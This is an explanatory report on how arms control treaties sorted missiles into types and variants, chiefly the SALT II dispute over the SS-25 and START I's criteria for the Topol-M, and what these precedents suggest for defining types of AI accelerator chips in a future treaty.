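# Defining new types and variants of AI accelerators in a treaty

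## Why a treaty sorts missiles or chips into types

Arms control treaties usually limit weapons by type. A type is a class of items that a treaty treats alike, so whatever a government declares about the class applies to every item in it. A missile is a new type if it differs from every previously declared type by at least the margin the treaty sets. If it differs by less, it belongs to an existing type, though its owner may declare it a variant, a subclass that inspectors can tell apart from the rest. To make either judgement, the two sides compare the missile with a baseline, which consists of an earlier item and its recorded values. A treaty on AI accelerators, the processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, would need the same terms, and its drafters would have to decide how much a chip must differ from earlier ones to count as a new type.

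No treaty limiting AI chips is in force as of early December 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington that September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though their governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The chip limits that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards were American ones, under which Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump had already rejected a slowdown of AI development, and the executive who proposed one conceded that a verifiable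 US-China limit might be out of reach (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Practical experience with chip definitions therefore comes from US export rules and the products that companies designed around them, and all other definitions are only proposals.

### Counting what nobody can see

Negotiators turned to types because they could not see how many weapons each missile carried. By the 1970s one missile could carry several reentry vehicles, the heat-resistant bodies that each bring a weapon down on its own target. Only a physical inspection could show how many were on a missile in its silo, and Lowenthal, in *The START Proposal* (1982), a study for the US Congress, thought that the Soviet Union and perhaps the United States would refuse such inspections. But each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance and count the reentry vehicles as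 the missile released them. Harold Brown, as US defence secretary, had testified that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to build up a record.

The parties therefore watched a missile type in the open and applied the result to every missile of that type in the ground. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified, defined launchers of multiple-warhead missiles by the types developed and tested for that purpose, according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Lowenthal quotes the slogan for the rule, "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed", in which MIRV refers to multiple warheads with separate targets. Such a rule, which gives every item of a type the same number under the treaty's limits, is called an attribution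 rule. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, took the idea so far that "warhead" in its text is only a unit of account and never a physical object, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*.

The need to sort chips into types is less obvious, because an inspector can switch a chip on and time it, which nobody can do with a warhead in a silo. Types help because there are so many chips to test. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Testing each one for a minute on a single test bench would take about 38 years. With types, inspectors can test a few samples and then confirm that the remaining chips match. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that any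 agreement that limits computing power must specify which chip types to track, since inspectors need to know which boxes to open.

Draft AI treaties already use missile treaties as a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each party to locate, inventory and consolidate its large clusters of AI chips within 120 days, and to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. It cites START I's exchange of data on the location of declared arms.

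### What the label decides

Under START I, a missile's classification could determine whether it was lawful at all. The treaty let the parties keep a reduced number of existing heavy missiles, in practice 154 Soviet ones, but banned the deployment of new heavy types, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. A missile was heavy if its launch weight exceeded 106,000 kilograms or its throw-weight (the weight of the warheads, dispensing device and decoys it could deliver) exceeded 4,350 kilograms. If any one missile of a type exceeded either limit, the whole type counted as heavy.

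A missile's type also determined how many warheads it counted as. Each side could have 6,000 attributed warheads, and a party could not build, test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its type's number. The owner could not simply pick a low number for a new type. The treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* sets a minimum for most new types, equal to 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,050 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms, this gives 420 ÷ 100 = 4.2, so the missile would count as at least four warheads even if it carried one.

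Finally, inspectors could tell from the label what to compare. A new type had to differ from every previously declared type, though it could differ from one in the number of stages and from another in first-stage diameter. If the owner relied on a difference in launch weight, the other side could have both missiles weighed. A missile whose dimensions differed from others of its type by more than three percent, but by less than the new-type margin, had to be a variant. Variants had to be "distinguishable", with functional differences that the other side could observe from afar or during an inspection. If such a difference was not visible from the outside, the owner had to add one that was. Meeting these requirements took effort, and the United States declared no variants of its B-52 test bombers partly because it would have had to exhibit the differences.

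START I classed a missile still in testing as a prototype. The main limits did not apply to it until its owner had flight-tested more than 20 missiles of that type, deployed a launcher for it, or accepted a warhead number for it. This gave the owner time to change or cancel the design.

### How the incentive turns

Whether an owner wants a new item to count as a new type depends on how the treaty treats new types. Suppose a treaty bans new types and lists a single accelerator, type A, with a recorded speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second. It sets the threshold for a new type at a 10 percent difference in speed, faster or slower. A company has a successor that runs at 1,120 trillion, which is 12 percent faster and therefore illegal. If the company can arrange a test that yields 1,090 trillion, the chip is only 9 percent faster and still counts as type A, so the ban gives the company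 a reason to understate the difference.

A treaty could set a points limit instead of a ban. Each party might be allowed accelerators worth a million points, with a chip counting for one point per 100 trillion operations per second of its type's recorded speed. Each type A chip would count for 10 points, so a party could hold 100,000 of them. The faster chip would count for 11.2 points if its owner declared it as a new type, and the party could hold only 89,285. If the owner declared it as type A, the party could hold 100,000, with 12 percent more computing power than the negotiators intended. The owner again has a reason to understate the difference between the chips, this time to keep the point total low.

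With a slower chip, the company has a reason to overstate the difference from the baseline. Say it also makes a chip that runs at 920 trillion. That is 8 percent below the baseline, so the chip belongs to type A and counts for 10 points, more than its speed warrants. If the company can get it recorded at 900 trillion, the chip becomes a new type at 9 points, and the party may hold 111,111 of them. A designer can get either result without falsifying a test, by building the chip to run at exactly 1,090 or 900 trillion.

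Real treaties have both overcounted and undercounted weapons. In Lowenthal's example, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos. It had tested the missile with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with three, so the true total was 1,650, while a strict type count, at seven per missile, gave 3,850. Lowenthal noted that an owner whose missiles each count as seven has good reason to load seven. New START, the treaty of 2010, undercounted the weapons on aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that it counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles but counted each heavy bomber as one warhead. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START*, a hostile review, cited a Russian news agency's figure of 12 to 24 missiles or bombs for each of those bombers. An owner would therefore want any new bomber to fall under the same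 rule.

START I's negotiators set the margins for a new type to keep parties from escaping an old count. They meant new-type status to require "significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing", in the words of the Federation of American Scientists. A change in throw-weight could make a missile a new type only if it was an increase of at least 21 percent, combined with a change of at least 5 percent in the length of the first stage, so a party could not claim a fresh count by reducing an old missile's throw-weight. Such a rule suits missiles because a longer first stage requires new tooling and a new series of tests, whereas a chipmaker can change a chip's speed by a fifth with much less effort.

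### From die to server

An accelerator starts as a pattern of circuits that a factory prints many times onto a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, each with one full copy of the pattern. Much of an accelerator's die consists of copies of one arithmetic unit for multiplying matrices. A packaging plant then joins one or more dies to stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, which sit right beside the main die so that data travels only a short distance. The housing that holds the dies and memory is the package. The package goes onto a board or module with its power supply circuits, and a server builder puts several modules, often eight, into one machine with ordinary processors and network cards. Fast links between the accelerators let them work on one model together.

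Few companies can do the early steps of production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* propose monitoring the memory, the logic dies, and then packaging, testing and server assembly. According to the same notes, large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplying parts distinguish today's AI chips from others, such as phone chips. Those features may be enough to identify a chip as an AI accelerator, but they are much less useful for telling one accelerator from another.

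Names are also a poor guide to type. The die usually has an internal code name, while the package or module has a sales name and the server has another. Makers sometimes sell several forms of a chip under one name, such as a plug-in card and a module with a higher power limit. A treaty that defined types by sales name would let makers decide what counts as a new type. A two-die package would count twice if the treaty counted dies but only once if it counted packages.

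Binning adds a further complication. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and accelerator dies are large. With one defect per ten square centimetres of silicon, to take a round figure, a die of eight square centimetres has 0.8 defects on average, and only about 45 percent of dies (e^−0.8) have none. Throwing away the rest would be ruinous, so the maker bins the dies by testing each one, sorting them by how much of each works, and selling them as different products with parts switched off. Some of those parts work, and the maker has disabled them only to fill orders for a cheaper model or to stay within a legal limit.

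A die's peak speed is the number of active units, times the operations each performs per clock tick, times the clock rate. For example, a die might have 100 units that each perform 4,096 operations per tick, running at 1.5 billion ticks per second. Sold with 90 units active, it reaches about 553 trillion operations per second, and with 70 active, about 430 trillion. The second product is 22 percent slower, so a 10 percent margin would classify the two products as different types even though they use the same die. If the maker then raises the clock rate of the 70-unit product to 1.75 billion ticks per second, it reaches about 502 trillion operations per second, which is only 9 percent slower, and the two products would count as the same type.

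Die revisions raise the opposite difficulty, because the silicon changes but the speed may not. Makers correct faults and alter circuits after the first dies come back from the factory, and they label each version, or stepping, with a code such as A0, A1 or B0. Under a common convention, a new digit means that only the wiring layers changed, and a new letter means a deeper redesign. Most revisions fix bugs, but some allow a higher clock rate, and the two kinds may look the same from the outside.

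### What an inspector could establish

| Trait | How to establish it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of dies | By eye and ruler with the lid off, or by X-ray | Little, short of rebuilding the package |
| Number of memory stacks | By eye, beside the main die | A dummy stack in an unused place |
| Memory capacity and speed | By running a program that fills the memory and times it | Firmware that hides part of the memory |
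| Die revision | From markings, or from a code that the chip reports | Relabelling, or altered firmware |
| Active arithmetic units | By running a test, with the maker's records as a check | Units that the maker could switch back on |
| Peak speed | By running a known calculation | Clock and power limits in firmware |
| Links between chips | Connectors by eye, working speed by running them | Links that fuses or firmware have turned off |

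US export rules rely on both a chip's peak speed and its die area. They use total processing performance, which depends on peak speed, and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by die area.

For a treaty, it matters a good deal whether a fuse or firmware limits a chip, because an update can change firmware. A fuse is a microscopic link in the circuit that the maker burns during testing, normally for good. Burning fuses is a common way to shut off a faulty unit. Firmware is software stored with the chip that sets clock rates and power limits. A speed test does not show which one sets the limit. If an inspector measures 430 trillion operations per second, that is the chip's speed under its present settings. To find out how fast it could run, the inspector would need the maker's records of the burned fuses and some control over the keys that approve new firmware.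 START I's requirement of a visible difference would help only in part. Two products binned from the same die could carry different markings on the package, but inspectors would still have to check those markings against the maker's test data.

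## The SS-25 and the five percent rule of SALT II

Under SALT II, signed in 1979, a missile counted as a new type if it differed from older ones by more than five percent. The definition gave no measurements for the older missiles. Within four years the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over whether the SS-25 was a prohibited new type or a lawful update of a missile from the 1960s. The answer depended largely on how much weight the old missile could carry, which the two governments disputed.

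### The text of Article IV(9)

*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) defines a new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in Article IV(9) and in the agreed statements printed beneath it, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed with the treaty. Each side agreed not to flight-test or deploy new types of ICBM, except for one new type of light ICBM. Its launch-weight and throw-weight could not exceed those of the heaviest light ICBMs that either side had in service when the treaty was signed.

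Under SALT II, an ICBM counted as new if it had a different number of stages from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979, or if any stage used a different type of propellant (liquid or solid). It also counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five percent. This applied to decreases as well as increases, so a missile six percent shorter than its predecessor was new.

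The one permitted new type had no predecessor, so its baseline came from its own flight tests. Every missile of the type had to have the same number of stages and the same propellants as the first one launched. Its size and weight could change until the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. The values at that point became the baseline, and later missiles had to stay within five percent of them. For example, if the throw-weight was then 2,000 kilograms, the throw-weight of every later missile had to be between 1,900 and 2,100 kilograms. Over the last twelve of those launches, no value could vary by more than ten percent from any other, so one unusual launch could not easily set the baseline. The owner also had to tell the other side the dates of the first launch and the launch that fixed the values.

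The weight limits had exceptions for lighter loads, but no similar exceptions for increases in weight. An owner could fly or deploy a missile with fewer reentry vehicles or fewer penetration aids, such as decoys, than the type had carried in tests, even if this cut its launch-weight or throw-weight by more than five percent. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms might have flown with ten reentry vehicles of 200 kilograms each. With six, it would carry 3,200 kilograms, a fall of 20 percent, and still belong to the same type. The owner could also load less propellant, but only alongside a cut in reentry vehicles or penetration aids, and only if the two reductions accounted for the whole loss of weight.

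SALT II therefore had a careful procedure for measuring future missiles but none for existing ones, so each side had to rely on whatever it had recorded during tests of the older missiles years before.

### Why the margin was five percent

Neither government wanted a rule so strict that it would stop its own programmes. The Carter administration first tried to ban all modifications to ICBMs, including changes to guidance systems and reentry vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a review by John Pike and Jonathan Rich. The US Defense Department objected as much as the Soviet side did, because it had its own modernisation plans. It also became clear that changes of less than five percent would be hard to detect with aerial photography and remote monitoring. The delegations agreed on the substance of the five percent rule in 1978.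 One senior American official expected it to allow "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters".

The two sides negotiated the number of new types separately. The United States wanted to be able to deploy the MX, a large missile with many warheads. Soviet negotiators wanted to block the MX and protect a planned single-warhead missile, a solid-fuel successor to their ageing SS-11. Each side proposed a total ban on new types, but at different times, and they eventually agreed to allow each side one new light ICBM, with either one warhead or several. Most Carter officials believed that this would force the Soviet Union to choose between the SS-11's successor and a missile like the MX.

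After the delegations had agreed on five percent, the Soviet side suddenly suggested limiting only increases in size. That would have let either party build any number of smaller missiles without using up its one new type. American analysts suspected that Moscow wanted to build both of its planned missiles, and the final text kept the limit on both increases and decreases. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Ralph Earle, who led the US delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction on new types "only a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

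### Two missiles from Plesetsk

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, at its Plesetsk range, and told the United States that this was its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested a second missile there, the SS-25, which had a single warhead and could travel on a truck. (American documents call the missiles SS-X-24 and SS-X-25 before their deployment, with X for experimental.) The Soviet Union at first gave no formal explanation for the second missile. When the United States asked, it replied that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13.

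The SS-13 was an odd missile to modernise. The Soviet Union had first tested it in 1965 and had deployed only 60, because the guidance system and solid-fuel motor had problems. But the SS-13 and the SS-25 both had three solid-fuelled stages, so Washington could base its objection only on the five percent tests. In *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25* (1985), a memorandum for the deputy secretary of state, the State Department official James Timbie explained that the American objection was based on the difference in throw-weight.

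At first the United States was not sure enough to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation. In early 1983 officials said privately that the two missiles differed substantially in dimensions and throw-weight, but in March Ronald Reagan conceded publicly that it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. The administration raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body in which the two governments discussed compliance. Reagan made the first formal finding in his report to Congress of 23 January 1984, which the Reagan Library (1984) has published in summary. He judged the SS-25 a "probable violation" of the limit of one new type, and called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous".

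That report made a second charge, which would hold even if the SS-25 were an old type. SALT II required the reentry vehicle of certain existing single-warhead missiles to weigh at least half of the throw-weight. The rule covered missiles with a bus, the small upper stage that aims and releases reentry vehicles. A missile with a bus and a light reentry vehicle has spare capacity, so its owner could quickly add warheads. The finding that the SS-25's reentry vehicle was too light rested on the one test for which the United States had data.

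A year later, the administration no longer expressed doubt. In a directive of 6 February 1985, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985), Reagan cited "convincing evidence gathered from two years of Soviet testing" that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. Bill Gertz of the Washington Times obtained an account of a secret report that followed in December. In *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (1986), he wrote that more than 20 flight tests had shown "a completely different missile" with 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13. The 1986 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's annual survey, called deployment of the SS-25 a "clear violation". The Americans had learned a good deal about the SS-25 from the extra tests, but they could not have learned anything more about the SS-13 from them, and the 1985 directive mentioned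 no new evidence on that missile.

SALT II had never entered into force, so the charge in the 1984 report was that the Soviet Union had violated a political commitment. The United States had announced in 1981 that it would not ratify the treaty, but in 1982 Reagan decided not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He restated this policy in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227*.

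### The Soviet reply

Soviet officials disputed the American measurements but not the rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they said the United States had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight because its data on the missile's payload were inaccurate. In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, added that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. The Washington Post described his argument as a matter of technicalities and reported that Washington rejected it. Its account gives no Soviet figure for either missile.

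On the second charge, Soviet officials insisted that the SS-25's reentry vehicle weighed more than half of the throw-weight. They implied that the test missiles had carried a lighter package of instruments in its place. In early 1984, the Federation thought that four or five flights were too few to check this.

The explanation helped the Soviet Union with one rule but hurt it with the other. Suppose the Americans had observed a throw-weight of 900 kilograms in a test, of which the object in the reentry vehicle's place weighed 400. That is 44 percent, less than the required half. The bus and its equipment make up the other 500 kilograms, so a real reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least 500 kilograms to meet the requirement. But the throw-weight would then be at least 1,000 kilograms, and the SS-25 would be even further from the SS-13 than the test had suggested.

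Moscow could have made two other arguments under the treaty but made neither. Some analysts noted that the SS-25 might technically pass as a version of the SS-24, the permitted new type, which could change in size until its 25th launch. The Soviet government could not argue this while it was calling the missile an SS-13. Some American officials expected it to argue instead that the SS-13 had no bus, since missiles without one fell under a much looser rule on reentry vehicle weight. The SS-25 would have met that rule, but it did have a bus.

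Moscow also answered with complaints about American compliance. When the December 1985 report came out, the official news agency Tass dismissed its charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. The United States may have had its own problem with the same treaty article, because it had chosen the MX as its new type and was also designing the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile. American officials said the Midgetman broke no rule because it was still far from its first flight.

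### Fifty percent or double

Published accounts disagree about how much more the SS-25 could carry than the SS-13. The better-attested figure is 50 percent, which appears in the secret report of December 1985 and which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave publicly in 1986. A later reference page, the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* (one of the missile's Soviet designations), states that the US government credited the SS-25 with twice the SS-13's throw-weight, but it cites no document.

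Uncertainty about the SS-13's throw-weight could explain the difference between the two figures, 50 percent more and double. The reference page lists a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25. If that was 50 percent more than the SS-13's, the SS-13 could carry about 667 kilograms, and if it was double, 500. An estimate of 583 kilograms for the SS-13, give or take 14 percent, would cover both. Uncertainty about the SS-25 could have the same effect. The page also gives a range for its payload, from 1,000 to 1,200 kilograms, which would be 67 to 100 percent more than an SS-13 throw-weight of 600 kilograms.

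The definition of throw-weight also mattered, because the treaty included the bus in most cases and, of the two missiles, only the SS-25 had one. American intelligence estimated that the reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of the SS-25's throw-weight. If that throw-weight was 1.5 times the SS-13's, the reentry vehicle weighed only 60 to 75 percent of the SS-13's throw-weight. On the American figures, the extra throw-weight did not go into a heavier warhead.

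### Measuring from an uncertain baseline

The Federation of American Scientists concluded in 1984 that nobody could substantiate the charge, because the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight and throw-weight. Administration officials conceded at the time that they knew too little about the SS-13 to make a direct accusation. The Federation held that there was no violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above five percent. This put the whole burden of proof on the accuser, even though the country that owned the missile kept the data needed to meet it.

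A narrow margin doesn't work when the baseline is poorly known. Suppose that the best estimate of an old missile's throw-weight is 600 kilograms, give or take 15 percent, so the true value lies between 510 and 690. The owner now tests a missile that carries 700 kilograms, and nobody disputes that measurement.

| True throw-weight of the old missile | Range within five percent | Status of a 700-kilogram missile |
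|---|---|---|
| 510 kg | 484.5 to 535.5 kg | New type, 37 percent above |
| 600 kg | 570 to 630 kg | New type, 17 percent above |
| 690 kg | 655.5 to 724.5 kg | Same type, 1.4 percent above |

The accuser can prove a violation only if the new missile's throw-weight is more than 724.5 kilograms or less than 484.5. An honest owner cannot prove compliance at all, because a missile within five percent of every possible baseline would need a throw-weight of at least 655.5 kilograms and at most 535.5. With a five percent margin, compliance can be proved only if the error in the baseline is also smaller than about five percent.

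The SS-25 was a less marginal case, if the American estimates were roughly right. By those estimates it carried 900 kilograms, 50 percent more than the 600-kilogram baseline set by the SS-13. For the SS-25 to comply, the true baseline would have to be at least 857 kilograms, 43 percent more than the estimate, which would be a very large error even for 1960s intelligence. Akhromeyev's version required smaller errors, because it assumed the Americans were wrong about both missiles. If the SS-25 carried 18 percent less than they thought and the SS-13 carried 18 percent more, the figures become 738 and 708 kilograms, a difference of only about 4 percent. An outsider who did not know how large the errors in the American estimates were could not rule this out, though both errors had to favour Moscow.

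The Soviet Union could also choose which old missile to compare with the new one. The treaty had no list of missiles eligible for modernisation, and the Federation thought that with more foresight the United States would have insisted on one. A country that can choose freely has good reason to pick the missile that the other side has measured least accurately. For AI accelerators, negotiators could test samples of every listed chip before signing and keep the samples, which SALT II's negotiators could not do with Soviet missiles. They would also have to record the clock and power settings used in each test, or the parties could later dispute them.

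### What the encryption hid

Analysts can measure a missile's length from photographs, but they have to calculate its throw-weight, and the best evidence for that is telemetry, the readings a missile transmits to the ground during a test. The Washington Post described 40 to 60 channels of telemetry per missile. The Soviet Union began to encode some of them in the mid-1970s, after the SS-13's tests. The Americans had poor instruments when the SS-13 was tested, and good instruments but partly encoded signals when the SS-25 was tested. In at least one SS-25 test, the US surveillance ships near the impact zone were also reportedly out of action.

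SALT II allowed telemetry encryption except where it impeded verification. The United States had not asked for a total ban, because its negotiators thought Moscow would never accept one. For several years they could not mention telemetry, because doing so would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept. A Soviet negotiator finally raised the subject. Both the negotiators and later Reagan officials admitted that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a judgement call.

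Soviet encryption reportedly rose sharply around 1981, and officials told the Post that it was heaviest on the SS-25. Earle's "subjective view" was that the Soviet Union had increased it once the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The Soviet government said it had stayed within the permitted range, while the United States accused it of deliberately impeding verification. The encryption made it harder to check the Soviet claims about the SS-25's weight, but decoding it would still not have produced a reliable figure for the SS-13.

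### How the dispute ended

The two sides never agreed on what the SS-25 was. Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would stop observing SALT II, citing Soviet violations as the main reason. By June, according to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s, "each one a violation". On 28 November the United States deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding one of the treaty's numerical limits. In early 1987, Reagan wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that SALT II was now "behind us" and left the SS-25 out of that year's compliance findings. The Soviet Union continued to deploy the missile and had about 288 in place when START I was signed in 1991.

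The military stakes had always been modest. Many American officials and analysts wanted both sides to move to single-warhead mobile missiles, which are hard to destroy in a first strike and therefore less tempting to attack. The Scowcroft Commission, a panel that advised Reagan on strategic forces, had recommended such missiles in 1983. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the SS-25 posed no foreseeable threat to American security, and that its reentry vehicle was too heavy for the missile to carry a second one. The Federation's own *RT-2PM* page casts doubt on the second claim. It records at least one test with four warheads, and possibly one with two in 1991, though no multiple-warhead version followed.

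### Where the missile came from

Later evidence on the SS-25's origin favours the American side. According to the same page, the Soviet government ordered its development on 19 July 1977, almost two years before SALT II. Alexander Nadiradze's Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology developed it from its earlier mobile missiles, the SS-16 and the shorter-range SS-20. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 to replace the SS-11. It was thus very probably the missile that Soviet negotiators had tried to protect in the 1970s, and Moscow ended up with both of the weapons that American officials had expected it to choose between. According to the page, the Soviet Union presented the SS-25 as an SS-13 upgrade because SALT II allowed only one new missile.

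The 1977 order also fits the Federation's earlier suspicion that Soviet negotiators had the SS-13 loophole in mind when they drafted the rule, but does not prove it. The Federation's 1984 review, however, described the SS-16 as a follow-on to the SS-13, which would make the SS-25 a more distant descendant of the older missile. Descent was irrelevant under Article IV(9), so a missile from a new design bureau could count as an old type if its measurements matched, and a direct successor was new if it was six percent longer.

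The SS-16 would have been a more natural baseline, but SALT II banned that missile by name, along with production of its third stage and reentry vehicle. In February 1985 the White House ordered a further study of whether the SS-25 complied with that ban.

The SS-25's resemblance to the SS-20 caused trouble again when the two governments negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated the SS-20 but not the SS-25. American negotiators worried that an SS-25's launch canister could hide an SS-20. They obtained the right to measure neutrons from a closed canister, because an SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern from an SS-25's single warhead. The two sides agreed on the measuring procedure in December 1989.

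## Topol-M as a variant under START I

START I replaced SALT II's single five percent margin with a separate margin for each characteristic, most of them wider. Russia later built the Topol-M, a successor to the SS-25 (which Russia calls the Topol). It was heavier and thicker than the SS-25 and could apparently carry about a fifth more. SALT II's rule would have made the Topol-M a new type. Under START I it was a variant of the SS-25, and the two governments agreed to list it as one.

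### What a false claim could gain

SALT II allowed only one new type of missile, which gave Moscow a reason to describe a new missile as a version of an existing one. START I allowed new types, with exceptions such as heavy missiles, but fixed the number of warheads that each type counted as carrying. The Memorandum of Understanding, the treaty's data annex, listed the numbers for types that existed in 1991, and a party could not raise them later. The SS-25 counted as carrying one warhead, so a party could lawfully put three on it only if the missile became a new type with its own number.

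A party might also use a false new type to lower its count. The treaty restricted "downloading", which meant removing warheads from a missile and counting it at the lower number. The two sides settled on a limit of 1,250 removed warheads, spread over at most three types, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports*. If a party had 200 missiles counted at ten warheads each and could pass them off as a new type counted at four, it would take 1,200 warheads off its count without using any of its downloading allowance. The 40 percent rule, which tied a new type's minimum warhead number to its throw-weight, blocked the most blatant claims of this kind. A White House fact sheet on the treaty listed preventing undercounting as one purpose of the rules on new types.

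George H. W. Bush warned Mikhail Gorbachev in June 1991 that a party would have "a clear path to evade START limits" if it could easily declare a missile new, because new and existing types came under different rules (*Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev*). Bush also wanted a boundary between new and existing types that each side could check, so that the two governments would not keep quarrelling over which missiles were new.

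### The seven criteria

To count as new, an ICBM had to differ from every ICBM type declared before it in at least one of these respects:

- a different number of stages
- a different propellant, solid or liquid, in any stage
- a launch weight at least 10 percent higher or lower
- a length at least 10 percent greater or smaller, measured without the front section that holds the reentry vehicles
- a first stage at least 10 percent longer or shorter
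- a first stage at least 5 percent wider or narrower
- a throw-weight at least 21 percent higher, together with a first stage at least 5 percent longer or shorter

The treaty blocked some easy ways to create a new type. It defined a stage as a section with its own engine that could add more than 1,000 metres per second to the missile's speed, so an owner could not gain a stage by adding a bus. An owner also could not create a new type by moving a silo missile to a submarine. According to the official US commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, such a missile would keep its old warhead number and come under the rules for both land-based and submarine-launched missiles.

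Under the 34th statement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, both changes in the last criterion had to be measured against the same earlier missile. A missile could not meet the criterion by exceeding one earlier type by 21 percent in throw-weight and differing from another by 5 percent in first-stage length.

START I also provided the baselines that SALT II had lacked. Each side declared its missiles' technical data in the Memorandum of Understanding and exhibited the missiles so that the other side could measure them. The dimensions of retired types stayed in the record, partly to serve as a baseline for later missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*.

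The rules on weight were less settled. The treaty defined launch weight as the greatest weight of a fully loaded missile at first-stage ignition, as shown in flight tests. But the negotiators had not worked out how the other side would weigh the missiles if an owner based its claim on launch weight. In a joint statement of 29 July 1991, two days before the treaty was signed, they promised only to agree on a procedure before the owner deployed such a missile (Federation of American Scientists, 1991).

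### Variants, versions and prototypes

If a missile's dimensions differed from those of its type by more than three percent but fell short of the new-type margins, its owner had to declare a variant. The owner could also declare one for a smaller difference. A variant kept the warhead number of its type, so inspectors learned from the declaration what they would see, but the way the missile was counted did not change. The rule referred only to dimensions, so as worded it allowed an owner to make a missile heavier, or able to carry more, without declaring a variant.

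The treaty used a separate word, "version", for mobile launchers, their shelters and support equipment. The owner declared versions based on external differences alone, whereas variants also had to differ in function. The drafters thought that "variant" implied a base model with derivatives, and "version" implied several models of equal standing. The Topol-M shows why the treaty needed both terms. Russia deployed it in silos and on trucks, and declared the same missile length, diameter and launch weight for both, but the launch canister was 1.95 metres wide for the silo and 2.05 metres wide for the truck. A treaty on accelerators might similarly need one term for differences in the chip and another for differences in the board or server around it.

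START I exempted prototypes from its main limits, so it barred owners from keeping them at submarine bases or at the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases, where they might have served as uncounted spares. The American Midgetman, which the treaty called the Small ICBM, was a prototype when the treaty was signed. Only a new type could have prototypes, so a modified SS-25 came under the SS-25's rules from its first flight.

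### How much, and how far

A missile can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance, so two throw-weights are comparable only at similar ranges. Under the State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, an existing type's official throw-weight was the greatest its owner had demonstrated in a flight test. For a new type, the owner had to calculate the most the missile could carry over 11,000 kilometres and demonstrate at least that much in flight.

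The owner could use its own method of calculation, but had to assume full propellant and a spherical Earth that did not rotate. It could assume that at most one percent of a solid propellant, or two percent of a liquid one, would be left over. The first seven flights normally did not count, but an early flight did if its throw-weight exceeded the highest from any later flight by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. This prevented an owner from testing a heavy load early and then having it ignored. The owner also had to announce two of the test flights in advance, which gave the other side time to position its instruments.

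To meet the 21 percent criterion, a new ICBM had to demonstrate the extra throw-weight over at least 11,000 kilometres, or 10,000 if it could not fly that far. The negotiators did not allow the 10,000-kilometre option for any missile declared new by comparison with the SS-25, which had already flown farther than that with its heaviest load. If the SS-25's successor had needed to fly only 10,000 kilometres, the Soviet Union could have shown a higher throw-weight partly by shortening the flight, with little redesign. Chip tests would similarly need to specify the number format and power limit, because an accelerator performs more operations per second on shorter numbers and at higher power limits.

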